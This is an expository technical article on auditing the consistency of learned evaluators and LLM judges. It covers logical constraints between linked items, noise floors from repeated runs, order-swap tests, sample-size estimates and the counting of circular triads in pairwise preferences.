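# Auditing the consistency of learned evaluators across linked items

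## What it means for an evaluator's judgements to be consistent

A learned evaluator is a trained model that assigns labels, scores, probabilities or preferences to items such as statements, answers to a question, steps of a proof or comments under a news article. Some evaluators are classifiers built for one task. Others, usually called judges, are general language models prompted to give a grade. People use evaluators where human grading costs too much, so there is seldom a full set of right answers to test them against. A consistency audit does not need one, because it checks items whose correct labels constrain each other and looks for judgements that cannot all be true.

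*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Macaw, a question-answering model of the time. Macaw answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?", but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?". These answers contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. Someone who knew nothing about sparrows could see that, but could not tell which answer to change. The contradiction depends on reading "a bird has feet" as a claim about every bird. The answers to "Is a penguin a bird?", "Does a bird fly?" and "Does a penguin fly?" can sensibly be yes, yes and no, because "a bird flies" is usually understood to allow exceptions.

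The statements behind those questions are linked items, meaning that their correct labels constrain each other. In an item graph, each item is a node and each link is an edge, so these items form a triangle. A constraint is the rule that the correct labels must satisfy. Here, if a sparrow is a bird and every bird has feet, then a sparrow has feet. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the general form, in which inputs that stand in a relation P have true answers that stand in a relation Q, even if nobody knows those answers. An evaluator whose outputs break Q is therefore wrong on at least one of the inputs. In the paper's example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team has to survive the group stage to win the cup.

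### Consistency and accuracy

Labels are consistent when they satisfy all the constraints at once, which is a much weaker property than being correct. An evaluator that answers yes or no to whether a sparrow is a bird, whether birds have feet and whether a sparrow has feet can give eight combinations of answers. The constraint rules out only yes–yes–no. Of the seven consistent combinations, only yes–yes–yes is correct, and in no–no–no all three answers are wrong. Similarly, a judge that ranked ten essays exactly backwards would be consistent even though it got every comparison between two essays wrong.

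An evaluator can also be mostly accurate but inconsistent. Suppose it labels a sparrow an insect, then correctly says that the sparrow does not have six legs, antennae or an exoskeleton. Three of the four labels are right, but insects have all three features, so the one wrong label breaks every constraint being checked.

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, found a milder version of this in a classifier built on BERT, an early language model. The classifier labelled pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and reached an F-score (a standard accuracy measure) of about 90% on its test set. If one sentence entails a second, and the second contradicts a third, then the first must contradict the third. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having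 lunch in Berlin", so the first and third sentences contradict each other. Among the triples where the classifier's own labels made this rule apply, it broke the rule about 46% of the time. That figure comes from a pool of unlabelled triples rather than the test set, so the two percentages don't describe the same set of labels. The model is long out of date, but newer evaluators have the problem too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep stable preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

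An evaluator's violation rate is the share of checked constraints that its labels break, and it depends a good deal on what counts as checked. A rule of the form "if L then R" holds trivially wherever L is false. Li and colleagues therefore computed two rates, one over all the examples and one over only those where L holds. Under their symmetry rule, if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. A BERT model trained on two standard datasets broke this rule in 18.1% of all sentence pairs, but in 59.6% of the pairs where it had labelled at least one direction a contradiction. A model that never used the label "contradiction" would score zero on the first rate. Mitchell and colleagues use the second. They questioned Macaw about 85 entities and checked the answers against 4,060 rules of the form "whatever is an A is also a B"; the smaller of two Macaw models broke 16.5% of the rules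 that applied. The no–no–no answers about the sparrow would be left out of this count, since the rule's condition never holds.

Measuring accuracy takes a gold label, a trusted reference label that usually comes from human raters. Some gold labels are more reliable than others. In the news comments studied in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026), the gold label is toxic if at least half of a comment's crowd raters called it toxic or very toxic, and most comments had only four raters. Gold labels can also break consistency constraints. Feng and colleagues ran their checks on people and found that up to a third of human verdicts on pairs of answers failed to reverse when the two answers swapped places. A mismatch with gold is therefore not always the evaluator's mistake. Accuracy and consistency are formally related, because a gold label is itself a constraint ("on this item the label must be X").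 Li and colleagues show that if all the constraints are of this kind, both of their violation rates reduce to the ordinary error rate.

### What each kind of output must satisfy

The constraints depend on what the evaluator produces.

| Output audited | How the items are linked | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preferences | Answers to one question, compared two at a time | No cycles such as A over B, B over C, C over A; the same winner when the two answers swap places |
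| True/false labels | Statements that imply or negate each other | Opposite labels for a statement and its negation; whatever a true statement implies is true |
| Probabilities | Events with a logical relation | An event and its negation sum to 1; no event is more probable than one it implies |
| Step labels | Later steps of an argument use earlier ones | No step counts as correct if it rests on an incorrect step |
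| Labels on conversation threads | Comments and their replies | The evaluator's error rate does not vary with a comment's position in the thread |

For preferences, *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) represents the verdicts as a graph in which each item is a node and each verdict is an arrow from winner to loser. The judge is transitive over the set if the arrows never form a loop. True/false labels have the longest list of consistency rules. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys negation, implication, transitivity and agreement with known facts. In one of its examples, Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

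Consistency checks on probabilities need some tolerance, because even a good forecaster's estimates vary from run to run. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) apply ten rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, including that the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of both. They count a check as failed only when the violation is at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

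The rule for step labels holds only under one reading of "correct". If the instructions define a correct step as one that follows from the previous steps, the rule doesn't apply, because a step can be valid even when it relies on a false one.

Conversation threads differ from the other four rows because no combination of labels is impossible, since a toxic reply to a polite comment contradicts nothing. A researcher can still require that the evaluator be free of structured errors, which are errors whose frequency depends on where an item sits in the graph. Such errors will create patterns that are not in the comments themselves. Yue compared crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments with the labels of Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. Under the crowd's labels, the share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply depth, while under Haiku's it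 rose by 0.93 points. Measuring structured error directly requires gold labels for at least a sample of the items, which the other four rows do not need.

### Neighbours and probability

Most links are looser than the sparrow's. They make some combinations of labels unlikely without forbidding them, and describing them takes a little probability.

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of labels, and these probabilities add up to 1. For example, a comment and a reply to it might both be toxic with probability 0.04, only the comment with probability 0.06, only the reply with probability 0.09, and neither with probability 0.81. A conditional probability is the probability of some labels given others. Here, the reply is toxic with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06) = 0.4 if the first comment is toxic, and 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.81) = 0.1 if it is not. A joint distribution can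 also represent hard constraints by giving impossible combinations a probability of zero, such as yes–yes–no for the correct answers to the three sparrow questions.

The neighbourhood of an item is the set of items directly linked to it. Now add a third comment that answers the second, and let the second influence the third with the same probabilities, 0.4 and 0.1. The first comment still carries some information about the third. If the first is toxic, the third is toxic with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22, and otherwise with probability 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13. But once the label of the second comment is known, the first adds nothing: the answer is 0.4 or 0.1 whatever the first comment was. This is the Markov property. Given the labels of its neighbours, an item's label is independent of all the rest:

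P(label of i | all other labels) = P(label of i | labels of i's neighbours)

Models of linked comments often assume that once the labels of a comment's neighbours are known, more distant labels give no further information about its own label. This assumption is popular because it lets a large graph be split into small pieces, though real conversations may or may not satisfy it. Even when the correct labels satisfy it, an evaluator's labels can violate it. Suppose nobody knows how readily a classifier calls comments toxic. Each "toxic" label it gives, even in an unrelated thread, then makes it more likely that its threshold is low, and therefore that it will flag the next comment too.

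### Three assumptions about neighbouring items

Audits get much cheaper if what happens among neighbours settles the matter. That hope comes in three versions, and each of them can fail.

The first is locality of judgement, the assumption that an evaluator's label for an item depends only on that item and its neighbourhood. Under locality, an auditor can ignore whatever else was in the prompt or the batch. Neighbours can still influence the label, sometimes considerably. When Yue had Haiku relabel each reply with the parent comment in view, the gap between its depth trend and the crowd's widened from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level. Locality fails when something outside the neighbourhood changes the label, and presentation order is a common possible cause. Feng and colleagues showed judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders, and the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed to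 reverse in 25.3% of them. Some of these failures may be run-to-run variation, but any effect of order violates locality because order is not a property of either answer.

A set of judgements can be inconsistent even when every small group of items within it is consistent. Checking items three at a time is quick and finds most of the obvious contradictions, but it misses a case that Liu and colleagues describe: A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D. The judgements on any three of these items are consistent, so the contradiction appears only when all four are checked together. Comparing A with C would reveal a loop of three items whichever won. If A won, the loop would be A, C and D, and if C won, it would be A, B and C. Many audits, though, work on sparse graphs, where no one has made that extra comparison.

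The third assumption, that agreement among neighbours is evidence of correctness, depends on their errors being independent. If each label is wrong one time in ten and the errors are independent, two neighbours are both wrong only one time in a hundred. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) works out what logic alone can establish when two experts take the same test. If they disagree anywhere, they cannot both be fully correct, but if they agree everywhere, any score is still possible, including zero. Likewise, when one evaluator labels linked items, a contradiction proves an error, but agreement proves nothing until someone shows that the errors are not correlated. In Yue's comments, the errors are correlated. Haiku wrongly flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Replies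 deep in a thread address other people far more often than opening comments do, so a deep reply and the one beneath it are both more likely to be wrongly flagged.

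## Choosing the links and measuring the noise first

A broken constraint counts against an evaluator only if the link is real and the evaluator would give the same labels on another run. Before checking any graph, an auditor therefore needs to choose the links, have people review a sample of them, ask the evaluator the same questions again, swap the order of any options it compares, and work out how many checks the audit needs.

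### Where links come from

The safest links are the ones an auditor builds, such as by writing the negation of a statement or by adding "P and Q" and "P or Q" to two statements P and Q. Nobody has to judge whether such a link holds, as long as the wording expresses the intended logic. Wording errors become a real concern when a language model writes the statements. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write compound forecasting questions, then used another model call to remove malformed sets, such as those with a "negation" whose conditions for settling the question were not the opposite of the original's. They also had a model score 2,000 possible combinations of questions for relevance and kept the best 200 for each consistency rule. Without this filter, the test would have included questions that combined unrelated topics, such as the value of SpaceX given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest,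 and inconsistency on those is weak evidence about ordinary use.

Other links come with the data. A forum records which comment each reply answers, and a labelling scheme may place "threat" under "toxic". Checking that these links exist mostly means looking for deleted parent comments, duplicates and misfiled replies. A link can exist without imposing a constraint. A hierarchy supports the rule "every threat is toxic" only if the definitions allow no exceptions, which we can check by reading them and trying to think of one. This is feasible even for a large dataset, because a tree of 40 labels has only 39 links however many items it covers.

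At scale, a model usually finds the links in free text. It determines whether one statement implies another, or which earlier steps a reasoning step relies on. It should not be the model under audit, which could get a link wrong and then label both items to fit the error. The main safeguard is to have people review a random sample of the links.

*GRID* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracts graphs of security facts from threat reports, such as which malware exploits which flaw, and uses GPT-5.4 mini to judge the edges one at a time. Three human reviewers checked 378 of the model's judgments and agreed with 86.0%. In 187 of these, the model had to decide whether an extracted graph captured a known edge, and the reviewers agreed with 91.4%. In the other 191, it had to decide whether an extracted edge was supported by the article or matched a known edge. This second task is closer to a link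 check, and agreement was only 80.6%. The published percentages imply that, on this task, the reviewers rejected 13 of the 105 edges the model accepted (12.4%) and would have kept 24 of the 86 it rejected (27.9%).

Another link judge could easily do worse. The team had refined its prompts on pilot outputs, and the reviewers marked whether they agreed with the model's verdict, which may have biased them towards it. A false link makes the audit report violations that aren't there, whereas a missing link only shrinks the audit, though it may also skew it towards easy cases.

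### How false links swamp an audit

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 links, of which 900 are real. The evaluator breaks the constraint on 3% of the real links, which gives 27 genuine violations. It also breaks the constraint on half of the 100 false links, which adds 50 false alarms. The audit therefore reports 77 violations, and 65% of them are false alarms.

Half is a plausible figure. If two statements are unrelated, an evaluator that rejects half of all statements will reject the second in about half of the cases where it accepts the first, which breaks the rule "if the first is true, so is the second". Even a perfect evaluator would do this, and it would show a violation rate of 5% with no genuine violations.

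In general, let q be the share of links that are false, v the violation rate on real links and w the violation rate on false ones. Then

measured rate = (1 − q)v + qw

In the example this is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 7.7%. Leaving the false links in and solving for v requires a precise value of q. If q is the security study's 12.4% and w is still one half, false links add 6.2 points to the measured rate. But the 12.4% is 13 out of 105, a small sample with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 20%, so the addition could be anything from under 4 points to 10. That range is too wide to measure a true violation rate of 3%. Estimating a 10% share of false links to within 3 points takes about 385 reviewed links.

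It is usually better to remove the false links, and reviewers can get most of the benefit without reading all 1,000. In the example, reading the 77 flagged links would expose all 50 false alarms. The 50 false links that raised no alarm would stay in the count, but they would lower the rate only from 3.0% to 2.8%. Reviewers should judge each link without seeing the evaluator's labels, or they may make excuses for the evaluator.

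### Asking the same question again

Temperature controls how much chance enters into a language model's choice of each word. Even at temperature 0, when the model should always take the likeliest word, its verdicts don't repeat exactly. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gave four judges the same comparisons ten times each, at temperature 0 and with the model version fixed. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. The flips probably come from how cloud servers batch and route requests, though the experiments did not isolate the cause.

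The flips are concentrated in close comparisons. About one comparison in eight produced all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flips, and its verdicts on those comparisons flipped about 40% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports the same unevenness at temperature 1.0, with average flip rates near 14% for two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, over 29 tasks, but 56% for GPT-4.1-mini on a single reasoning task.

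Labels on single items vary too. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models on tasks such as marking content safe or unsafe, using items likely to be uncertain. The models changed their verdicts between 2% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 9% (Grok-4.1 Reasoning) of the time, averaged over plain repetition, a random string added to the instructions, and swapped order.

None of these figures can replace a measurement on the auditor's own items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0, but on a different set of comparisons, MT-Bench. Its verdicts differed from its own majority verdict 3.9% of the time, about thirty times Ayyagari's figure for the same model. The two measures are defined differently, but that can't explain so large a gap. My guess is that the items explain it, because Ayyagari's comparisons all pit a newer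 model against an early GPT-4, which probably leaves few close calls.

Repeats give a noise floor if we assume that each label differs from the evaluator's usual answer with probability e, independently of the others. A statement and its negation then clash when exactly one of the two labels differs, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e), or 5.8% if e is 3%. The same noise gives different floors for different constraints. For the sparrow questions, whose usual answers are all yes, the rule breaks only when the third answer changes and the other two don't, so the floor is e(1 − e)², or 2.8%.

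Real noise is concentrated on hard items, so it is better to estimate the noise floor from repeated runs. The auditor runs the evaluator five or ten times on each item, finds the item's most common label, and notes which constraints these labels satisfy. The auditor then redraws each item's label from a randomly chosen run and counts how often those constraints break, which gives the noise floor. The constraints that the most common labels break are the ones worth investigating.

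An audit should run the evaluator at the temperature used in practice. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score student essays three times each at temperature 0.7, and found that the setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the model. An audit at temperature 0 would miss that variation. All five version updates in the study also shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If one of two linked items is labeled before an update and the other after it, the update alone can break the constraint between them. Scoring the same 20 essays under both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, but the smallest, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

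### Swapping the order of two options

When a judge compares two answers, the second test is to swap their order. The judge passes if it picks the same answer both times or calls a tie both times. Feng and colleagues call the share of pairs that fail this test the intra-pair instability. They used 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

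Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest failure rates of 13 models, 0.072 on the easy set and 0.250 on the hard one. GPT-5-Chat's rates were 0.143 and 0.436, so the "nearly a quarter" quoted earlier for both models fits Gemini but not this version of GPT-5. The human failure rate was 0.145 on the easy set and a third on the hard one, but different people judged the two orders of each pair, so both figures include ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

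The measure mixes the effect of order with run-to-run noise, which raises the score. Because the score is an average over 9,750 pairs, it will be stable across runs even if many of the individual verdicts are not. Feng and colleagues repeated the whole test ten times on two Qwen models and found that the score hardly moved, which they take as evidence that it captures the judge's underlying reasoning and not random variation, but a score that includes noise could be just as stable.

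Norman and colleagues' data let us roughly separate noise from the effect of answer order. They tested 17 judges in March and April 2026, at temperature 0 and with built-in reasoning suppressed, asking each question three to five times. They also turned off caching, because stored answers would make the repeats look perfectly consistent. If a judge differs from its majority verdict in a share d of runs, two runs can disagree at most 2d of the time. The table compares this upper limit, calculated from their figures, with the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. JudgeBench is a harder set of 350 items with objectively correct answers.

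| Judge | MT-Bench: noise alone, at most | MT-Bench: order swapped | JudgeBench: noise alone, at most | JudgeBench: order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 11.4% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.4% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.0% | 18.9% | 2.6% | 36.7% |
| Mean of 17 judges | 6.2% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 17.3% |

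If the swap figures compare single runs, noise could account for every changed verdict from Claude Opus 4.6 and most of those from GPT-5.4-mini. Qwen 3 8B almost always gives the same verdict when asked the same question again, so nearly all of its changes come from the order. An audit needs both repeat and swap tests, because repetition alone would not have revealed this order effect.

A cleaner design is to ask each question several times in each order and compare disagreement within an order with disagreement between orders. Any extra disagreement between orders is the effect of order. Before checking any comparisons for cycles, the auditor should record as undecided any pair whose verdict depends on the order.

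### How many checks an audit needs

If the checks were independent, estimating a violation rate of 5% to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, would take

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 checks

Only checks where the rule applies count towards the required number. If a rule's condition holds in one case out of five, the auditor needs about 9,100 cases.

Linked items are rarely independent. Ten answers to one prompt make 45 pairs and 120 triples, and each pair belongs to eight of the triples, so one odd verdict can affect eight checks. Treating the 120 triples as independent evidence gives a confidence interval that is too narrow.

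The remedy is to bootstrap over prompts. The auditor draws as many prompts as the original sample had, at random with replacement, keeps all the triples from each one, and recomputes the violation rate. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the rates gives the interval. Where there are no prompts, the auditor can resample whole threads, articles or other groups that share no items. Sunkavalli resampled essays in this way, and Ayyagari resampled both prompts and runs. In Ayyagari's rankings of ten models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, four to six of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small to distinguish from chance. This was mainly because the sample of prompts was limited, so running the judge more often would not have fixed it.

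Dependence between checks on the same prompt also raises the number required. With m checks per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the number grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. An auditor would have to estimate ρ from a pilot. If it is 0.05, using ten answers per prompt, which give 120 triples, raises the requirement from 1,825 triples to about 12,700, or 106 prompts with 4,770 pairs to compare. Five answers per prompt give only ten triples and ten pairs, so at the same correlation the audit needs 265 prompts but only 2,650 pairs. Designs with more prompts and fewer answers each will often need fewer comparisons. In either design, the order swap doubles the number of comparisons, and the repeats multiply it again.

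## Checking pairwise comparisons for cycles

A judge that compares answers two at a time may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The three answers then form a circular triad, and no ranking of them agrees with all three verdicts.

### Counting circular triads

The auditor takes n answers to one prompt and has the judge compare all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, then draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair. Mathematicians call the resulting graph a tournament because it resembles the results of a competition in which everyone plays everyone else once.

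The number of wins is enough to count the triads. In any triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two. An answer with a_i wins does this in C(a_i, 2) triples, where C(a, 2) = a(a − 1)/2 is the number of ways to choose two of the answers it beat. Subtracting these from the total number of triples, C(n, 3), leaves the circular ones:

d = C(n, 3) − Σ C(a_i, 2)

Suppose A beats four other answers, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. The answers have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so the number of circular triads is d = 10 − (6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2. These triads are {B, C, E} and {B, D, E}. Both include the verdict that E beats B, and reversing it would give the consistent ranking A, B, C, D, E. An auditor would check that verdict first, although the cycles could also come from two wrong verdicts, C over E and D over E.

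In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned the count into a coefficient that is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. For odd n it is

1 − 24d / (n³ − n)

and for even n the denominator is n³ − 4n. The example gives 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

A score of 0.6 is weak evidence of consistency for five answers, because a judge that tossed a coin for every pair would average 0.5 and would reach 0.6 or more 47% of the time. The coin-tossing average also depends on the number of answers, n. It is 3/(n + 1) for odd n, so a score of 0.5 is no better than coin tossing on average for five answers, but much better for fifteen. The share of triples that are circular is easier to interpret, because coin tosses make it 25% on average for any n. In the example it is 20%. One prompt with five answers can't show much, so the auditor should pool the triples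 from many prompts.

The formula needs a winner for every pair, but some judges declare ties, and the order swap will leave other pairs undecided. In that case, the auditor can count cycles directly among the triples in which all three pairs have a winner, and report how many triples were dropped. The dropped triples will mostly be close ones, where cycles are most likely, so the measured cycle rate will be too low. Missing pairs also allow longer cycles that contain no circular triad. These require other tools, such as Hodge decomposition, which splits the verdicts into a ranking and a cyclic remainder.

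### How many cycles noise produces

Suppose a true ranking A, B, C exists, and the judge gets each of the three comparisons wrong with probability e, independently. A cycle can arise in two ways. Either only the verdict on A and C flips, with probability e(1 − e)², or the other two verdicts both flip and this one doesn't, with probability e²(1 − e). Together these give the noise floor:

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

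If a judge has a consistent ranking but flips 5% of its verdicts independently at random, 4.75% of triples will form cycles. If it chooses every verdict at random, 25% will. A measured rate of 4% would therefore be no evidence of incoherent preferences in a judge that flips 5% of its verdicts.

The formula assumes all pairs are equally noisy, but a clearly better answer seldom loses to a clearly worse one. If the two close pairs, A–B and B–C, each flip 10% of the time and the distant pair, A–C, flips 1% of the time, the probability of a cycle is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99, or 1.8%. With the average flip rate of 7%, the formula gives 6.5%. An auditor who relied on that figure would set the floor too high and might dismiss a real problem. Redrawing each verdict from repeated runs avoids this error because each pair keeps its own flip rate.

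Noise probably causes many of the cycles. Liu and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 and found that the more often a model repeated its own majority verdict, the more transitive its verdicts tended to be.

Position bias can hide cycles. If a judge always picks whichever answer comes first and the auditor always shows the lower-numbered answer first, the verdicts will rank the answers by number, with no cycles. If the auditor randomises the order within each pair, the same judge will produce cycles in 25% of triples.

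Something like this may explain a result for Mistral-7B in Liu and colleagues' tests. When it compared summaries for coherence, 95.1% of sampled sets of five had no cycles, slightly more than the 94.8% for Gemma-2-9B. Yet only 59.9% of Mistral's verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped, compared with 78.1% of Gemma's. This is another reason to treat pairs whose verdict depends on the order as undecided.

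### Why the published measures differ so much

Studies of language-model judges use several measures of transitivity, and the same judge can score very well on one and very badly on another. Liu and colleagues sample sets of K answers and report the share that contain no cycle, which they call s_tran(K). *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a non-transitivity ratio, which is the share of sets of k answers that contain a violation of transitivity. If there are no ties, this ratio equals 1 − s_tran(k).

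*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts answers instead of sets. It reports the share of answers that belong to a strongly connected component, which is a group in which a chain of verdicts leads from each answer to every other.

The table shows the average result on each measure for two hypothetical judges that never declare a tie. The first follows the true ranking but reverses 5% of its verdicts at random, and the second picks every winner at random.

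| Measure | 5% of verdicts flipped | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Triples that are circular | 4.75% | 25% |
| Sets of four containing a cycle | 13.8% | 62.5% |
| Sets of five containing a cycle | 25.9% | 88.3% |
| Answers in a cyclic component, seven per prompt | 36.8% | 96.0% |

The rates for sets of four and five climb so quickly because a set with one cycle counts as much as a set with several. Measuring by components exaggerates inconsistency even more. If seven answers form a perfect ranking except that the worst one beats the best, only 5 of the 35 triples are circular, but all seven answers belong to one component.

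Ties can also put answers in a cyclic component when the settled verdicts contain no cycle. Yu and colleagues compared each pair in both orders and, when the verdicts disagreed, recorded a tie by drawing an arrow in each direction. A single tie between the best and worst of seven answers is enough to put all seven in one component. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge and answers from seven models, 67.96% of the answers were in cyclic components. It's hard to say how much of that is circular preference and how much is sensitivity to order.

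Wang and colleagues record a tie when the two presentation orders give different verdicts. Besides cycles, they count it as a violation if A ties with B and B ties with C but A doesn't tie with C, or if A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C. The violation rate was 11.7% for GPT-4o and 7.2% for Llama 3.1 70B on sets of four answers, and 24.3% and 15.2% on sets of five. Most of the violations involved ties.

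A rule that ties must be transitive is questionable. A judge might be able to distinguish two essays only if their quality differs by at least 3 points out of 100. It would call a tie between essays worth 60 and 62, and between essays worth 62 and 64, but would correctly prefer the 64 to the 60. The rule counts this as a violation, although the judge's only error is that it cannot detect small differences.

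The remedy in *TrustJudge* adds up the judge's probabilities for each outcome across the two orders and picks the most likely one. It cut GPT-4o's violation rate on sets of five from 24.3% to 6.0%. Part of that drop may come from turning ties into wins, which removes tie violations even if the judge's preferences are no more coherent. An audit should therefore report strict cycles separately. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) used GPT-5 as one of their judges in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*. They left out cycles made only of ties and found that prompts with more of the remaining short cycles tended to give less accurate rankings.

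Feng and colleagues measure how far the verdicts are from the nearest ranking. For six answers compared in both orders, their score is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit some ranking, with ties allowed. If a pair's verdicts fail to reverse when the answers swap places, at least one of them must change, so the score can't be lower than the number of such pairs. The next table gives both numbers for the hard set.

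| Evaluator | Changes needed per question | Pairs that failed the order swap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.08 | 3.75 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 6.70 | 6.54 | 0.16 |
| Human reviewers | 6.52 | 4.98 | 1.54 |

The order swap accounts for almost all of both models' scores. Reversing a stable verdict, one that the judge gave in both orders, takes two changes, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts required at most one such reversal per six questions. GPT-5-Chat has a much worse score, but less of it can come from cycles among stable verdicts. The human figure comes from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions, and it again includes disagreement between people.

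Measures that record only the winner of each comparison ignore how close the verdict was. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that if A surely beats B and B surely beats C, it matters whether the judge gives A a 49% chance against C or no chance at all. Both results are cycles, but the first is nearly consistent.

Their soft measure uses the judge's probabilities. If p is the probability that A is better than B, the log-odds are s_AB = ln(p / (1 − p)). In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, each answer has a strength, and the log-odds are the difference between two strengths. It follows that

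s_AC = s_AB + s_BC

Xu and colleagues predict each of the three probabilities from the other two, measure the gap between prediction and observation with a standard distance between probability distributions, and average the three gaps. The same check can be applied to win rates between models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, its own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. GPT-4-Turbo's answers should therefore also win 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's, but they won 72%.

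The soft measure can penalise a judge that has no cycles. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with 90% confidence, its verdicts form a perfect ranking. But the model multiplies the 9 to 1 odds from the first two comparisons to get 81 to 1, so it predicts 98.8% for A against C, and the judge gets a worse score because it was only 90% confident. The measure also requires the judge's probabilities, which not every provider makes available.

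### Close answers and unlucky documents

Xu and colleagues tested how cycles depend on the gap in quality. They took answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a set of general user requests, and chose triples of models with large or small differences in ability. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperature 0. They called each judge twice in each order and averaged the results.

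GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were cyclic on 3.98% of instructions when each of the three models was clearly better than the next, and on 8.45% when all three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate stayed between 20.9% and 22.9% whatever the gap, not far from the rate coin tossing would produce. Position bias affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on over 96% of instructions, so averaging the two orders often left it with no clear preference.

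Noise would produce the same pattern in GPT-4-Turbo, since verdicts on close answers flip more easily. Xu and colleagues argue that something else is involved too, because some cycles remained on instructions where none of the three verdicts depended on the order of the answers. That rules out position bias as the cause of those cycles, but noise could still explain them, because two verdicts on a near-tie will often agree by chance.

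Cycles that are rare among triples can still affect many prompts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four judges (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini) compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles in pairs on four criteria, judging each pair three times. Depending on the judge and the criterion, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were circular, but 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one cycle.

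Finding cycles in many articles is less alarming than it sounds, because eight summaries make 56 triples, any of which can form a cycle. If a judge knew the true ranking and flipped verdicts at random, cycles in 0.8% of triples would mean at least one cycle in about 16% of articles, and cycles in 4.1% of triples would mean at least one in about 60%. On coherence, Llama 3.1 70B had cycles in 0.8% of triples and 33% of articles, while Mistral Small 3.1 had them in 4.1% of triples and 50% of articles.

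Llama's cycles were spread over more articles than uniform noise would produce. This would be expected if most flips involve summaries of similar quality. Among eight ranked summaries, a flip between the first and third creates one cycle, while a flip between the first and last creates six. The same number of cycles is therefore spread over more articles when the flips are between closely ranked summaries.

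Mistral's cycles were more concentrated, though with only 30 articles the gap between 50% and 60% could be due to chance. On its worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were circular. Random verdicts would average 14, and the maximum for a set of eight is 20, so Mistral's verdicts on that article showed no sign of a ranking.

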